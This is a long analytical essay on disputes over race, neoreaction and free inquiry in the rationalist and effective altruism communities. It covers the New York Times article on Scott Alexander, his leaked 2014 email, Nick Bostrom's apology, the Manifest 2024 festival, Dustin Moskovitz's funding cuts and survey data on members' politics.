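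Opinion didn't divide neatly between left and right. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* lists eight writers, besides Alexander, who criticised the New York Times and three who defended it. The critics included Freddie deBoer, who is a Marxist, and Robby Soave of the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* accused the paper of misinforming its readers and of refusing Alexander the anonymity it had recently granted in similar cases. Matthew Yglesias, on Slow Boring, called the article "terrible" but thought Alexander too conspiratorial about it. Alexander believed the paper had punished him for embarrassing it. His evidence was a warning from unnamed people "in the know", and even if Metz's article was unfair, that doesn't show it was revenge.

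A claim that the blog led clever people in Silicon Valley towards the far right lay behind the quarrel over quotations. Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* answered that technology leaders had backed the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Trump from their platforms after the Capitol riot. That reply is less convincing now that several prominent investors support Trump, although participants in the Culture War Thread mostly disliked him. Aaronson, who had spent many hours helping Metz with the story, accepted a weak form of the claim in *A grand anticlimax*. He thought that if you teach people to think for themselves, some of them will think bad things, but he judged the benefit worth the risk.

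Kelsey Piper, a journalist with ties to effective altruism, told ZMD that she had advised Metz to check whether the blog really was a gateway by looking at Alexander's reader surveys, surveys of other groups, or traffic to right-wing sites. The article turned this into a demand that he "prove statistically which side was right". Her advice was good, and it would have been just as useful to the blog's defenders.

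### The 2014 email

Soon after the article appeared, Topher Brennan, an online acquaintance of Alexander's, published screenshots of an email dated 20 February 2014. Brennan, who had since deleted them, told the technology newsletter Newcomer's *Weekend reading* that they were "100% real". Alexander told the newsletter that he didn't want more articles about himself and would prefer not to contribute to them. Asked whether he had said anything about the email, he answered "No", and he neither confirmed nor denied writing it. The email is probably genuine, because Alexander would have had an obvious reason to deny a forgery.

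The text survives in *The Scott Alexander Email*, a commentary by the hostile critic segyges, who reproduces it in sections. In the email, Alexander explains to Brennan why he spends time on neoreactionaries. He begins with "HBD" (human biodiversity), the idea that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, which most geneticists reject. He calls it "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". His first supporting link is to a long post on differences in intelligence between Black and white Americans. He then asks Brennan never to tell anyone he said this, and threatens, perhaps as a joke, to leave the internet or take "horrible revenge".

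Most of the email is about what he got from the movement. He calls its output "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold". Criticising it brought his blog about five times the usual number of hits and let him spread what he considered its good parts. He thought that becoming a neoreactionary would be stupid and would make spreading them harder. He hoped his criticism would persuade the movement to drop its talk of monarchy, feudalism and traditional gender roles. He also liked some neoreactionaries and was happy to have them as commenters.

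segyges concludes that Alexander lies about his beliefs in public and attacks neoreaction in order to promote it. The evidence supports part of this. He did hold a view on race that he was hiding, and he did mean his criticism to carry some neoreactionary ideas to a wider audience. But the email is also full of contempt for the movement's politics, and segyges stretches several passages. From a link to a theory that poetry declined when universities expanded, segyges suggests that Alexander may blame the admission of Black students, and nothing in the email supports that.

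His public record was also less spotless than his defenders remember, though he was less secretive than his critics claim. In the 2019 post on Slate Star Codex, he wrote that the thread's "less outrageous" participants included people who oppose discrimination but think races might differ genetically, and that he sometimes sympathised with points made by the people he was describing. In 2021 he objected that the *Times* had implied he shared Murray's views on race. He was right about the post that Metz cited, but if the email is genuine, his objection gave readers a mistaken idea of what he had thought in 2014. He may have changed his mind by 2021, but he didn't say so in either the statement or his reply to the newsletter.

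So the *Times* used bad evidence for a suspicion that turned out to be partly justified, which should embarrass both sides. The email also weakens the part of the case for open discussion that treats the host as a neutral party who merely refuses to censor. Alexander thought some of his most controversial guests had found something important, and he wanted them there. People who defended him because they thought he was only being tolerant have a fair grievance. But the email isn't evidence about the thousands of others who read his blog without knowing what he believed, and holding it against them would be guilt by association.

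### RationalWiki and Wikipedia

In his 2019 post, Alexander complained about an article on him in a left-wing wiki, which he didn't name. It collected the most offensive things he had ever said, along with the most offensive things anyone had said on the forum, and it was climbing the search results for his name. Many rationalists think David Gerard, a former LessWrong regular, shaped much of their image on such sites.

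tracingwoodgrains sets out the case. Gerard has edited Wikipedia more than 200,000 times and has been an administrator there since 2004. He also helps to run RationalWiki, a site that mocks pseudoscience, right-wingers and, increasingly, rationalists. He was friendly to LessWrong at first and praised its members' intelligence. He soured on it over several years, put off by conversations about race and IQ, one of which made him give up going to meetups. He became fixated on Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. Most members regarded it as a curiosity, and Yudkowsky had deleted the original post. Gerard predicted that it would feature in every history of the site, and returned to RationalWiki's article about it hundreds of times.

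The profile alleges that Gerard used Wikipedia's rules on sources to influence its content. Editors classify publications as reliable or unreliable, and may remove material that rests on unreliable ones. Gerard argued for trusting outlets such as PinkNews and distrusting Quillette and The Free Press, and he removed citations in bulk. He also gave interviews to journalists on subjects he cared about, then made sure the quotations he wanted from their articles reached Wikipedia. If this is accurate, it is the strongest case for the selection argument, because one determined person can choose which oddity represents a whole community and then supply the citation.

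When the author asked for comment, Gerard replied that he couldn't see it as "any sort of productive use of my time" and pointed to the public record. The author isn't neutral either. He declares in the profile that he has strong opinions and a close view of the events, and a TracingWoodgrains is among the admirers Alexander quoted in his farewell to the Culture War Thread. A fair amount of the profile's own evidence also favours Gerard. He has nearly always used his real name, other editors supported many of his judgements about sources, and he usually cited a policy for his individual changes. Other former members of LessWrong share his reasons for disliking it. The profile also doesn't describe a plot between Wikipedia and the press. Cade Metz had spent years reporting on Wikipedia's internal fights, and some of his articles were about Gerard's misconduct.

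The profile is more persuasive about Wikipedia's rules than about Gerard's motives. An encyclopedia that relies on newspapers will repeat whatever reporters find interesting about a small community, which rarely includes its ordinary conversations. Gerard saw this problem himself. While he still liked LessWrong, he commented there that anyone a newspaper had ever quoted would laugh "hysterically in horror" at the idea of calling newspapers reliable sources.

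## The case for drawing lines, made by people inside

Some members and funders of the rationalist and AI safety communities think their friends complain too much about hostile outsiders, such as Wikipedia editors and newspaper reporters, and give too little thought to whom they themselves defend, fund and invite to speak at conferences.

Insiders who want to draw lines argue that if a group welcomes speakers who think Black people are born less intelligent, others will quietly go elsewhere, and the group will never learn who they were. These insiders also distrust decoupling, the rationalist habit of judging a claim separately from its history and from the person making it. The habit is useful for odd ideas such as insect welfare, but applied to race, they say, it leads people to treat an idea that eugenicists used to justify forced sterilisation as just another puzzle. They also argue that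 anyone who wants governments to act on AI needs allies, many of whom will avoid a movement known for entertaining such ideas.

One effective altruist wrote on the EA Forum in 2024 that the movement's principles had guided all of their major career decisions since early 2021, but that they were still embarrassed when someone at a party guessed they were part of it. The writer listed nine uncomfortable subjects worth arguing about, including whether it might be better for China to win the AI race, and asked why race and IQ had to be the test of open-mindedness when the topic bears on none of the movement's causes. That objection is harder to answer than the claim about lost members, which is hard to check because nobody has counted the people who never joined.

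### Nick Bostrom's email

Nick Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and did more than almost any other academic to make existential risk a subject of research. In 1996, as a student in London, he joined a thread about offensive ways of putting things on the Extropians mailing list, an unmoderated forum about future technology (extropianism is the first E in TESCREAL). According to Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, he wrote that he liked the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and thought it was true. He added that most people would hear it as hatred, which he illustrated with a racial slur.

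In January 2023 Bostrom heard that somebody was searching a mailing list's archive for embarrassing material, so he published his old email himself. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it disgusting and said he had apologised on the list within 24 hours. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care sometimes produces differences in cognitive capacity, and called this a moral travesty. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise, and he left that question to others.

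Several insiders objected to Nick Bostrom's apology as much as to the email. Habiba Banu's reply, which has 231 points on the EA Forum, criticised him for dwelling on the email's age and on his fear of a smear campaign. One reader of the post *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* took the sentence about genes as a dog-whistle. But a Nigerian member living in Britain thought slightly better of Bostrom for not pretending to hold a more acceptable view.

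Someone with no opinion on the science might write the sentence about genes, but so might someone with an opinion he would rather not defend. Bostrom did say that the email "does not accurately represent my views, then or now". But he never said that the claim about Black people was false, though he could have done so without harm to himself if he believed it was.

In its one-paragraph *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom’s email* (2023), the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central organisation, condemned his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and described the equal worth of all people as a core belief of the movement. The most popular reply, by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, attacked the statement. He complained that it linked to neither the email nor the apology, and that readers couldn't tell which one the Centre was condemning.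 He also denied that "all people count equally" was a core belief. Effective altruists often use a measure of healthy years of life that favours saving the young, and they argue about how much animals or digital minds matter. Habryka thought that people do matter about equally, because human minds differ so little, but he wouldn't promise to keep that view whatever the evidence showed.

Another member replied that the phrase only means one person's wellbeing is as important as another's, and that a young patient isn't worth more just because she has more to lose. The Centre said it had meant this, and edited its introduction to effective altruism to make that clear.

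Habryka was right about the ambiguity, but his philosophical point was a poor answer to a Black reader who wanted to know whether effective altruists looked down on her. Decoupling causes this problem even when nobody in the conversation is racist, because people hear philosophical qualifications about themselves as hedging.

Other replies concerned loyalty. One member accused the Centre for Effective Altruism of "publicly knifing a long-term colleague", and another disliked the "PR speak". Someone answered that a community can't build trust by keeping quiet about a leader's bad behaviour. The Centre later explained that it had drafted the paragraph as a quotation for journalists and shouldn't have posted it to members in that form.

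EdCentral reports that Oxford condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and opened an investigation. In August 2023 its investigators told Bostrom that they did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. The university closed his institute in April 2024, but it had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, before the email surfaced.

### Manifest

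The dispute over Manifest was about invitations the organisers had sent a few months earlier, whereas Bostrom's email was 26 years old when it came out. Manifest is a festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Manifold, a startup that runs such a market, and its sister charity Manifund held it in June 2024 at Lighthaven, Lightcone's venue in Berkeley. The 57 speakers on its website included Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, the election forecaster Nate Silver and Richard Hanania, a right-wing writer who had once published racist articles under a pseudonym and says he has left extremism behind.

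The following week *The Guardian* published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston about Lightcone. They reported a lawsuit's claim, which Habryka denies, that FTX money had helped to buy Lighthaven. They also named guests at Manifest and neighbouring events who had ties to eugenics or "scientific racism".

Days later, an attendee published *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024) under a pseudonym, for fear of harming relations with rationalists. The attendee called the *Guardian* article flawed. It had presented Simone and Malcolm Collins, who campaign for higher birth rates, as effective altruists, although they reject the label and members had mostly voted down their pitch on the Forum. But the attendee agreed that the event had given a platform to "a lot of problematic people", and classed eight special guests, across Manifest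 and a sister event, under eugenics or human biodiversity. If all eight had spoken at Manifest, they would have been 14 percent of its speakers.

The attendee's best evidence was that those guests had attracted people who came for the subject and who sounded out strangers with code words, such as an interest in "demographics", before saying what they thought. Curtis Yarvin, the neoreactionary blogger, wasn't at the conference but gave a party at his house afterwards. Most of this crowd went, along with some well-known members of the community who were probably just curious. Still, the attendee generally had a good time and would probably go again.

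Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), by another attendee, compared the event to a summer camp crossed with a family reunion and called the *Guardian*'s reporting "truly lamentable journalism". Austin Chen, an organiser, responded in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024). He had invited about 40 of the 60 special guests, so he asked people to be angry with him rather than his colleagues or the venue. He had looked for notable people who had something interesting to say and whom attendees would enjoy. Hanania had promoted prediction markets and written to a federal regulator in defence of one of them. Another speaker on the *Guardian*'s list had impressed Chen with a talk on screening embryos. Chen found some of Hanania's tweets "quite distasteful" and wouldn't have invited him for those alone.

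Chen also said that the organisers had worried, a couple of months beforehand, that they had invited too many controversial people. They feared what he called evaporative cooling, in which edgy guests drive reasonable ones away, similar to what a veteran of the Culture War Thread had described. He responded by adding guests who were "warm, kind and gracious", and admitted that he could have done more of this.

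The remedy didn't work for a professional forecaster who replied to Chen. The forecaster runs an AI think tank and builds forecasting tools, and would have been an ideal guest. But the forecaster stays away because of some speakers' statements about Black people, and wanted to talk about forecasting, not travel to a conference to "balance out" anybody. This comment is better evidence than a good deal of theorising about lost allies, since the person lost was an expert in both the conference's subject and AI.

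A Black attendee wrote that Hanania's presence had nearly kept them away too. At the conference they walked past someone asking Hanania why Black people "perform so poorly in so many domains". They had friendly conversations with several of the edgy guests, and told a man with a similar Twitter account what was wrong with it, which he took well. They preferred a culture that allows such conversations, but noticed that their own group was so often the target. Above all, they asked readers not to treat other people's disgust as a lack of curiosity.

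The critics also made mistakes. The forecaster accused Hanania of ranking the use of "they/them" pronouns as worse than genocide, then withdrew the example when others pointed out that his essay was about how deranged such priorities are. The pseudonymous attendee hinted that a speaker held objectionable views about the Holocaust, and later apologised because readers could tell who the speaker was. Both corrected themselves publicly, but anyone who saw only the first versions would have been misinformed.

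### Dustin Moskovitz withdraws

Moskovitz could also withdraw funding. On 14 June 2024, days after Manifest, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that Moskovitz's foundation would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants. Commenters soon worked out that these included the welfare of insects and wild animals, research on whether digital minds deserve moral concern, and much of the rationalist scene, including Lightcone.

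Moskovitz explained himself in the comments, mostly to Habryka. He agreed in spirit that people should follow arguments wherever they lead, but objected to how rationalists did it. He wrote that decoupling had become "a kind of purity test" that let in people with the most fringe opinions so long as they were right about one unpopular thing, and added, "I am not pure enough to follow where you want to go." He had first tried cutting individual grants, but found he couldn't predict which ones would cause trouble. In the end he preferred to lose some good projects, writing, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore".

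Habryka called the result a blacklist. He said that Lightcone plainly worked on AI safety, and asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy judge each project by its effect on AI risk. Moskovitz replied, in effect, that he objected to being the one who paid. He didn't want to find that he had funded a platform for somebody he "personally loathe[d]". He wrote that he couldn't set the community's norms, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

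Oliver Habryka offered a different motive in the 2025 podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He argued that Moskovitz became more anxious about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted Open Philanthropy. According to Habryka, staff could then recommend only projects whose risks were obviously low, not just low, because they had too little contact with the donor to argue for exceptions. Habryka was inferring this from outside, as a grantee who had lost his funding, and the hosts warned that the episode was one-sided.

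He was partly right, because Moskovitz himself wrote that some grants harmed the "EA brand" as well as him. But Moskovitz repeatedly rejected "PR risk" as a summary of his concerns, which also included the energy it took to defend work he wasn't convinced by and fear of retribution for his national political work. His words fit a donor who hated funding something, and would have stopped even if nobody was looking, better than one who only feared bad press.

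The dates suggest that Manifest was not the main cause. Open Philanthropy had already told the affected grantees by the time of the announcement, and Moskovitz described a problem that he had put up with "for a really long time". Some effective altruists also infer that Manifest was the last straw. Moskovitz did cite a Forum post "from last week" as a stark example of rationalists making room for fringe views, but he didn't name it.

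Moskovitz's withdrawal also hurt people who had nothing to do with race or conferences. Researchers on shrimp welfare lost a funder in the same announcement as Lightcone, because he wanted to answer for fewer causes. Drawing lines did not win allies everywhere, either. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy confirmed that Good Ventures considered itself the wrong funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He said that critics had exaggerated how far this went, and that his team recommended such work to other donors. Still, the movement's main donor was reluctant to fund some work on the right, and the movement later needed Republican allies.

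In October 2025 Berger wrote that Good Ventures would again consider research on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre policy work. By then Moskovitz had quit the Forum. *Evan Gaensbauer's Shortform* noted that other rich donors have long avoided the site but kept giving.

### A reader of the Sequences at DOGE

In early 2025 a Forum member criticized the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team with which Elon Musk cut federal staff and spending. The member had heard from a friend that a DOGE engineer named "Rationality A–Z", Yudkowsky's collected Sequences, as the book that influenced him most. The member was not surprised, writing that clever people are good at finding reasons for what they already want, so an engineer could think of himself as a technology-loving libertarian and accept the rest as "necessary evils". The member blamed Yarvin more than Yudkowsky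 and said Yarvin had converted some rationalists.

The evidence here is one man's website, and many thousands of other people have read the Sequences. The post also drew no replies, but it made a fair complaint about which ideas rationalists treat charitably. The member wished that more of them would "steelman" left-wing ideas, which means building the strongest version of an argument before answering it. Alexander had spent years looking for good ideas in neoreaction, and few rationalists have spent as long on Marxists.

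### What exclusion costs

People who oppose excluding guests for their views don't usually defend those views. Habryka's main concern was honesty. He argued that a community working on something as complicated as AI risk has to reach conclusions that outsiders find shameful or silly, and that its members will stop reporting such conclusions if they learn that some cost them their funding. Fear of AI was such a conclusion not long ago. Jonathan Paulson added that effective altruism should stay attractive to people who decouple heavily, because they are valuable to it and more such people will keep appearing.

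That is a good reason to protect odd ideas about AI, but a weaker reason to protect talk of race and IQ, which doesn't help anyone predict what an AI system will do. A rule against such talk need not restrict odd ideas about AI. Moskovitz's cuts did affect both, however, ending funding for work on digital minds as well as for the rationalists, so Habryka's fear had some basis.

The worry about who decides led to a better argument. Ben Millwood, replying to the pseudonymous attendee, said the trouble with racist beliefs is that they are "exclusionary", because their content hurts people who might otherwise attend. He distinguished this from being controversial, since nuclear power is controversial too and no conference should mind that. A commenter called River answered that the idea made no sense, because any belief Alice holds will keep some Bob away. Plenty of green activists, for example,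 would avoid a speaker who favours nuclear power. River argued that if Bob's absence is a reason to uninvite Alice, the people quickest to take offence will decide who gets invited.

Ben Stewart replied with a thought experiment in which Alice believes that everyone named Bob is an evil alien whom she should attack on sight, though she has never met one. River agreed that organisers could turn her away, but on the grounds that she might commit a crime. Jeff Kaufman then changed the example so that Alice isn't violent, but thinks Bobs have no moral worth and promises to be polite to them. Few Bobs would enjoy a conference she attended, but under River's rule they would have no grounds to complain.

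The nuclear case doesn't undermine Millwood's narrower version, which was meant to single out beliefs about people taking part in the discussion. But Peter Singer's views on disabled newborns are about people who might well be in the audience, and universities have faced demands to cancel his talks for that reason. The movement he inspired would have to uninvite him if it applied the test strictly. So the test identifies beliefs that need a strong reason for a hearing, and somebody must still judge whether the reason is strong enough.

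Exclusion may also harden people's views. If only the far right will talk to a young man with ugly opinions, he will hear nothing but those opinions. The Black attendee's conversation shows what can happen when such a man talks to someone else. However, nobody has followed uninvited speakers or their fans to see whether this happens, and Manifest's critics could reply that admirers of Yarvin also made new friends there.

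### Whether an invitation is an endorsement

Chen thinks an invitation means only that someone is worth hearing. Prediction markets need people who disagree enough to bet. Manifest staged a debate between Holly Elmore, who wants to pause AI development, and Brian Chau, who opposes regulating it, and nobody could endorse both. But Chen also weighed Hanania's tweets against his essays and kept a list of people he would not admit because of past misconduct. The organisers were already drawing lines, then, by excluding people for misconduct and treating offensive opinions as a fault that other merits could outweigh.

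People who want stricter lines think an invitation gives the guest attention, and often money, and shows the guest's followers that they are welcome too. On that view, it doesn't matter much whether the host agrees with the guest.

The camps also emphasize harm to different people. Chen offered to take the blame, but the harm fell on the forecaster who stayed away and on effective altruists who had to explain the event to colleagues. When a funder or a conference shuts people out, it harms the speaker, listeners who might have learned something, and grantees who were only incidentally involved.

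Moskovitz wrote that rationalists who want heavy decoupling should find donors who believe in it, and effective altruism could carry on separately. Habryka also wanted more donors, and had worked on grant programmes meant to attract them. Manifest was already funded separately, by tickets and corporate sponsors and not by any effective altruist funder, but *The Guardian* still tied it to effective altruism.

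## What members of these communities believe and how they vote

Critics drew conclusions about thousands of people in these communities from Manifest's roughly 60 special guests, who included Richard Hanania. The communities' members have also described their own politics in surveys. LessWrong's members have surveyed one another on and off since 2009, effective altruists have done the same since 2014, and Scott Alexander surveys his blog's readers most years.

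Most respondents in these surveys are left of centre, and few are conservative. Critics on the right therefore describe the members' party politics more accurately than critics on the left do. But critics on the left seldom claim that rationalists vote Republican. They claim that ideas about race and hierarchy gained acceptance among rationalists, and party labels are a poor test of that. LessWrong's 2014 survey included a better test, and its result is less favourable to the community.

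### What the surveys found

Alexander ran the 2014 survey, which offered respondents five labels: communist, conservative, liberal, libertarian and social democratic. According to *2014 Survey Results*, the last label had been "socialist" the year before. When the organisers changed the word but kept the description, about eight percentage points of respondents moved from "liberal" to "social democratic". Because people switch so easily between neighbouring labels, the table below combines the left-wing ones (liberal, social democratic, socialist, green, syndicalist and communist). It leaves out anarchists, who can be left-wing or right-wing. Later LessWrong surveys offered a longer list and asked people which label they identified with most.

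*EA Survey 2022* reports that 76.6 percent of the effective altruists who responded leaned left and 2.9 percent leaned right. Respondents could choose left, centre left, centre, centre right, right, libertarian or "other".

Alexander's questionnaires have included both a list of political labels and a scale from far left to far right. In an earlier one, the *SSC Survey*, he also asked readers, "Do you identify as a neoreactionary?" His newest had 5,975 respondents, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025). The table takes their party affiliations from *the general social survey and the acx survey*, whose author runs LessWrong's recent surveys. The author sorted the respondents' labels into American parties, mostly with AI-written code, and warns that the result should be treated with suspicion.

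| Survey | Respondents | Left of centre | Libertarian | Right of centre | Neoreactionary or reactionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2014 | 1,503 | 67.2% | 25.2% | 4.5% | 1.9% (from a second, longer list) |
| LessWrong, 2023 | 558 | 66.5% | 25.2% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| LessWrong, 2024 | 279 | 63.6% | 27.5% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Effective altruists, 2022 | 3,567 | 76.6% | about 6% | 2.9% | not an option |
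| Effective altruists, 2024 | 2,078 | 70% | 7.3% | 4.5% | not an option |
| Astral Codex Ten readers, 2025 | 5,975 | 65% (as Democrats) | within "other" (22%) | 10% (as Republicans) | within "other" (22%) |

LessWrong's figures changed little between 2014 and 2024. The left's share fell by 3.6 points, but only 258 people answered the question in 2024, so chance alone could move that year's share by about six points either way.

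Effective altruists seem to have shifted slightly towards the centre. The left's share fell by more than six points between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, too much to put down to chance in samples of that size. Most of the change looks like people on the left becoming more moderate. Of the 228 people on the left whom the organisers could match across the two surveys, 61 had moved to the centre left and one had moved to the right of centre. One member suspected that leftists had left the movement after its scandals, but people on the left were only slightly likelier than those in the centre to be missing from the later survey (77 percent against 74). Age explains little of effective altruists' leftward lean. Democrats outnumber Republicans by roughly two to one among the youngest American adults, a far smaller ratio than among effective altruists.

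There is less data on voting. In 2014, 221 LessWrong respondents were Democrats and 55 were Republicans, but 415 said they had no party. LessWrong also asked people whether they had voted, but not for whom, and 59 percent said yes in 2014 and 78 percent in 2024. The closest evidence on vote choice is Alexander's question about Trump. In early 2025, when nearly half of Americans viewed Trump favourably, 7.4 percent of Alexander's readers rated him 4 or 5 out of 5, up from 4.3 percent a year before. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024), which covered 5,981 people, readers who identified with LessWrong leaned slightly further left than the rest.

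*The general social survey and the acx survey* compares ACX readers with a national sample from 2024 that was 28 percent Democrats, 26 percent Republicans and 44 percent independents. This comparison is useful, though rough. The paper also compares where people place themselves between left and right, but that comparison is worthless because the paper converts readers' answers by rank, which puts the median reader near the middle of the national scale however left-wing that reader is.

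### How well the right's portrait fits

The surveys also bear on cultural criticisms from the right. The Dossier complained that effective altruism ranks utility above God, and about 80 percent of the movement's 2022 survey respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Among Alexander's readers, the figure was 77 percent in 2025, while 27 percent of Americans report no religion. The memo that circulated in the White House mocked the movement for preferring shrimp to families and listed veganism as a cause for alarm. In 2024, 25.5 percent of responding effective altruists were vegan and 20.3 percent were vegetarian. Rationalists eat more like everyone else. In 2014, 2 percent of LessWrong's respondents were vegan and 8 percent were vegetarian.

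The median respondent to the 2014 LessWrong survey rated their view on immigration 4 on a scale where 5 was the most open policy, so the *New York Post*'s jibe about open borders had some basis, at least for rationalists. The median respondent also thought human-caused global warming was 90 percent likely, so Trump was right that many of the people who warn about AI also believe in climate change.

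The label "woke" fits much less well. The same respondents rated feminism 3.67 out of 5 on average but "social justice" only 3.15, barely above the midpoint. The median answer on whether taxes and the minimum wage should rise or fall was exactly in the middle. A quarter called themselves libertarians, who are rare among American progressives. The respondents were mostly secular, with liberal views on abortion and immigration and mixed views on the economy.

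Members of these communities also differ in how much they worry about AI. Among Alexander's readers in 2025, 43 percent were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, 35 percent were not very or not at all worried, and the rest were neutral.

### Neoreaction around LessWrong

Neoreaction is older than LessWrong. Its founder, Curtis Yarvin, began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007, two years before Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, so the right-wing site Breitbart was wrong to report in 2016 that neoreactionaries had grown out of debates there. Yarvin did comment on Overcoming Bias, as Mencius, while Yudkowsky was writing there, but the two disagreed from early on. On his own blog Yarvin ridiculed Bayesian reasoning, the practice of adjusting probabilities as evidence comes in, which rationalists treat as the model of good thinking.

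LessWrong did give some reactionaries a meeting place, and several commented there regularly until about 2012. Michael Anissimov, who had worked for Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, started a neoreactionary blog with friends and called it More Right, a play on LessWrong. He later wrote *A Critique of Democracy*, a guide for neoreactionaries. In November 2013 a TechCrunch article by Klint Finley drew the technology press's attention to the movement. Yudkowsky publicly denied that More Right was an offshoot of LessWrong and said that his community stood for the Enlightenment.

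In March 2013 Alexander published a long, sympathetic summary of neoreactionary ideas, and that autumn he followed it with a rebuttal of about 30,000 words. Many outsiders learned about neoreaction through one or the other. Elizabeth Sandifer, a critic then raising money for a book on neoreaction and Yudkowsky, thought the summary was much better than the rebuttal, which in her view got lost in small details and never dealt with the big picture.

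Sandifer is more careful about Yudkowsky than many who cite her. Her *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Eruditorum Press, 2016) states flatly that he is not a neoreactionary and has shown "active hostility" to neoreaction's most noxious beliefs, and she apologises for anything she wrote that suggested otherwise. She fondly calls him a crackpot and counts him among the good guys in her book. Her claim is that when LessWrong was livelier, a significant part of its community was vocally neoreactionary and a larger part was happy to take such ideas seriously, with both shares out of proportion to the rest of the world.

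She got this from people who were active on the site, and says she discussed it at length with David Gerard, who was by then hostile to the site. The claim that neoreactionaries were over-represented doesn't depend on their accounts, because the 2014 survey also supports it.

Ten years after his rebuttal, Alexander asked whether it had been worth writing and tentatively decided that it hadn't. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?* he says the movement's supporters assumed he liked it because he engaged with it, and they filled his comment section for years. Its enemies assumed the same and harassed him. He also thinks neoreaction was "stillborn", because it wanted competent elites to rule just as American conservatives were turning to a populist, and because the alt-right won over the young people it had hoped to recruit.

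Alexander adds that better movements took over neoreaction's few good ideas. His examples include the campaign to build more housing, the study of why technological progress slows down, charter cities (new settlements that a company develops under special rules), and effective accelerationism (e/acc). Neoreactionaries had mixed with followers of the philosopher Nick Land, who was excited about machines replacing humanity, and Alexander thinks e/acc kept Land's enthusiasm for technology and dropped his ideas about race. Anyone who judges movements by their ancestry would then have at least as much reason to link opponents of AI safety to neoreaction as to link Yudkowsky to it.

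In the 2014 email, if it is genuine, Alexander wrote that he engaged with the movement because he wanted to spread some of its ideas. His retrospective leaves this out. The supporters who guessed that he liked part of what they were saying were right, though he never wanted a king. The claim that "it went nowhere" is also hard to maintain, even if the movement has few members, because JD Vance, now vice president, cited Yarvin approvingly in a 2021 interview.

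### Two ways to count 29 people

In the 2014 survey, 29 of the 1,503 respondents picked "neoreactionary" from the longer list of labels. In his retrospective Alexander recalls the whole movement as "a few hundred very online people". Suppose that means 300. Then:

- the share of LessWrong that was neoreactionary is 29 ÷ 1,503, or 1.9 percent;
- the share of neoreaction that was on LessWrong is 29 ÷ 300, or 9.7 percent.

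The 29 neoreactionaries on LessWrong were a very small share of the site's users but one in ten of neoreaction's followers. Their small share of users doesn't show that LessWrong was unimportant to neoreaction, and the one-in-ten figure doesn't show that neoreaction was important to LessWrong.

The first figure is more reliable, but it could be higher. Only 805 people chose a label from the longer list, and the others skipped the question or wrote in their own answer. Neoreactionaries were 3.6 percent of those 805. The second figure depends heavily on Alexander's memory, since the same 29 people would be 14.5 percent of a movement of 200 but 5.8 percent of a movement of 500. It is also probably too low, because many LessWrong users didn't take the survey. If only half of the site's neoreactionaries answered, there were 58 of them, or 19 percent of a movement of 300.

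Sandifer's claim that neoreactionaries were over-represented on LessWrong holds under almost any assumption about their total number. Even if there were 30,000 among 250 million American adults, a hundred times Alexander's estimate, they would be about one adult in 8,300. Among LessWrong respondents they were one in 52, about 160 times that rate.

The overrepresentation of neoreactionaries is less damning than it sounds, because a website for people who like long arguments about odd ideas will attract many kinds of odd people. In the same survey, 64 people had signed up to have their bodies frozen after death. That was more than twice the number of neoreactionaries, and they were surely even more overrepresented relative to the public. The survey also included 60 committed theists, although most people on the site were atheists.

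Neither fraction shows whether LessWrong converted anyone. Yudkowsky and Yarvin may have appealed to the same sort of contrarian reader, who followed links from one to the other. Or LessWrong may have taught some readers to distrust received opinion, which led them to question democracy. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't ask what people believed before they arrived. The group later shrank. By 2014 most of the committed reactionaries had moved to their own sites, and only six people on LessWrong identified as "reactionary" in 2023 and three in 2024.

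### What a label hides

Only 29 rationalists were neoreactionaries, but that would reassure few people who worry about racism in the community. Alexander's email shows that a rationalist could reject neoreaction and still think "human biodiversity" was probably partly right.

In the 2014 survey, 1,321 people rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the idea that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. The average was 2.93, but opinions were split. A quarter of the answers were 2 or lower, and a quarter were 4 or higher. At least 330 people therefore leaned towards the idea, more than eleven times the number of neoreactionaries.

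Most of the 330 people who agreed with human biodiversity can't have been on the right. The survey included fewer than 100 conservatives and neoreactionaries, so more than 230 of the 330 must have called themselves liberals, libertarians or something else. People who rated feminism highly tended to reject human biodiversity, but the correlation was only −0.36, so views on one account for about 13 percent of the variation in views on the other. A belief that most geneticists reject was common on the site, including among liberals, though the site was not full of neoreactionaries.

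The item's phrase "human biodiversity" is a euphemism, and some people may have taken it to mean only that populations vary. A 3 could mean real doubt or that someone had never heard the phrase. The survey is also twelve years old, and newer evidence is hard to get. Before releasing the data from his 2025 survey, Alexander deleted "some political questions that people might get in trouble for answering honestly". He had a decent reason, since respondents trusted him with their answers, but outsiders can't check the answers they would most like to see.

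Self-selection is a more general problem. LessWrong's survey had 3,083 respondents in 2016 and 279 in 2024. More than a quarter of the 2024 respondents had written a post that reached the front page, so as a group they were far more active than ordinary readers. The organisers of the effective altruists' survey suspect that less committed members tend not to answer.

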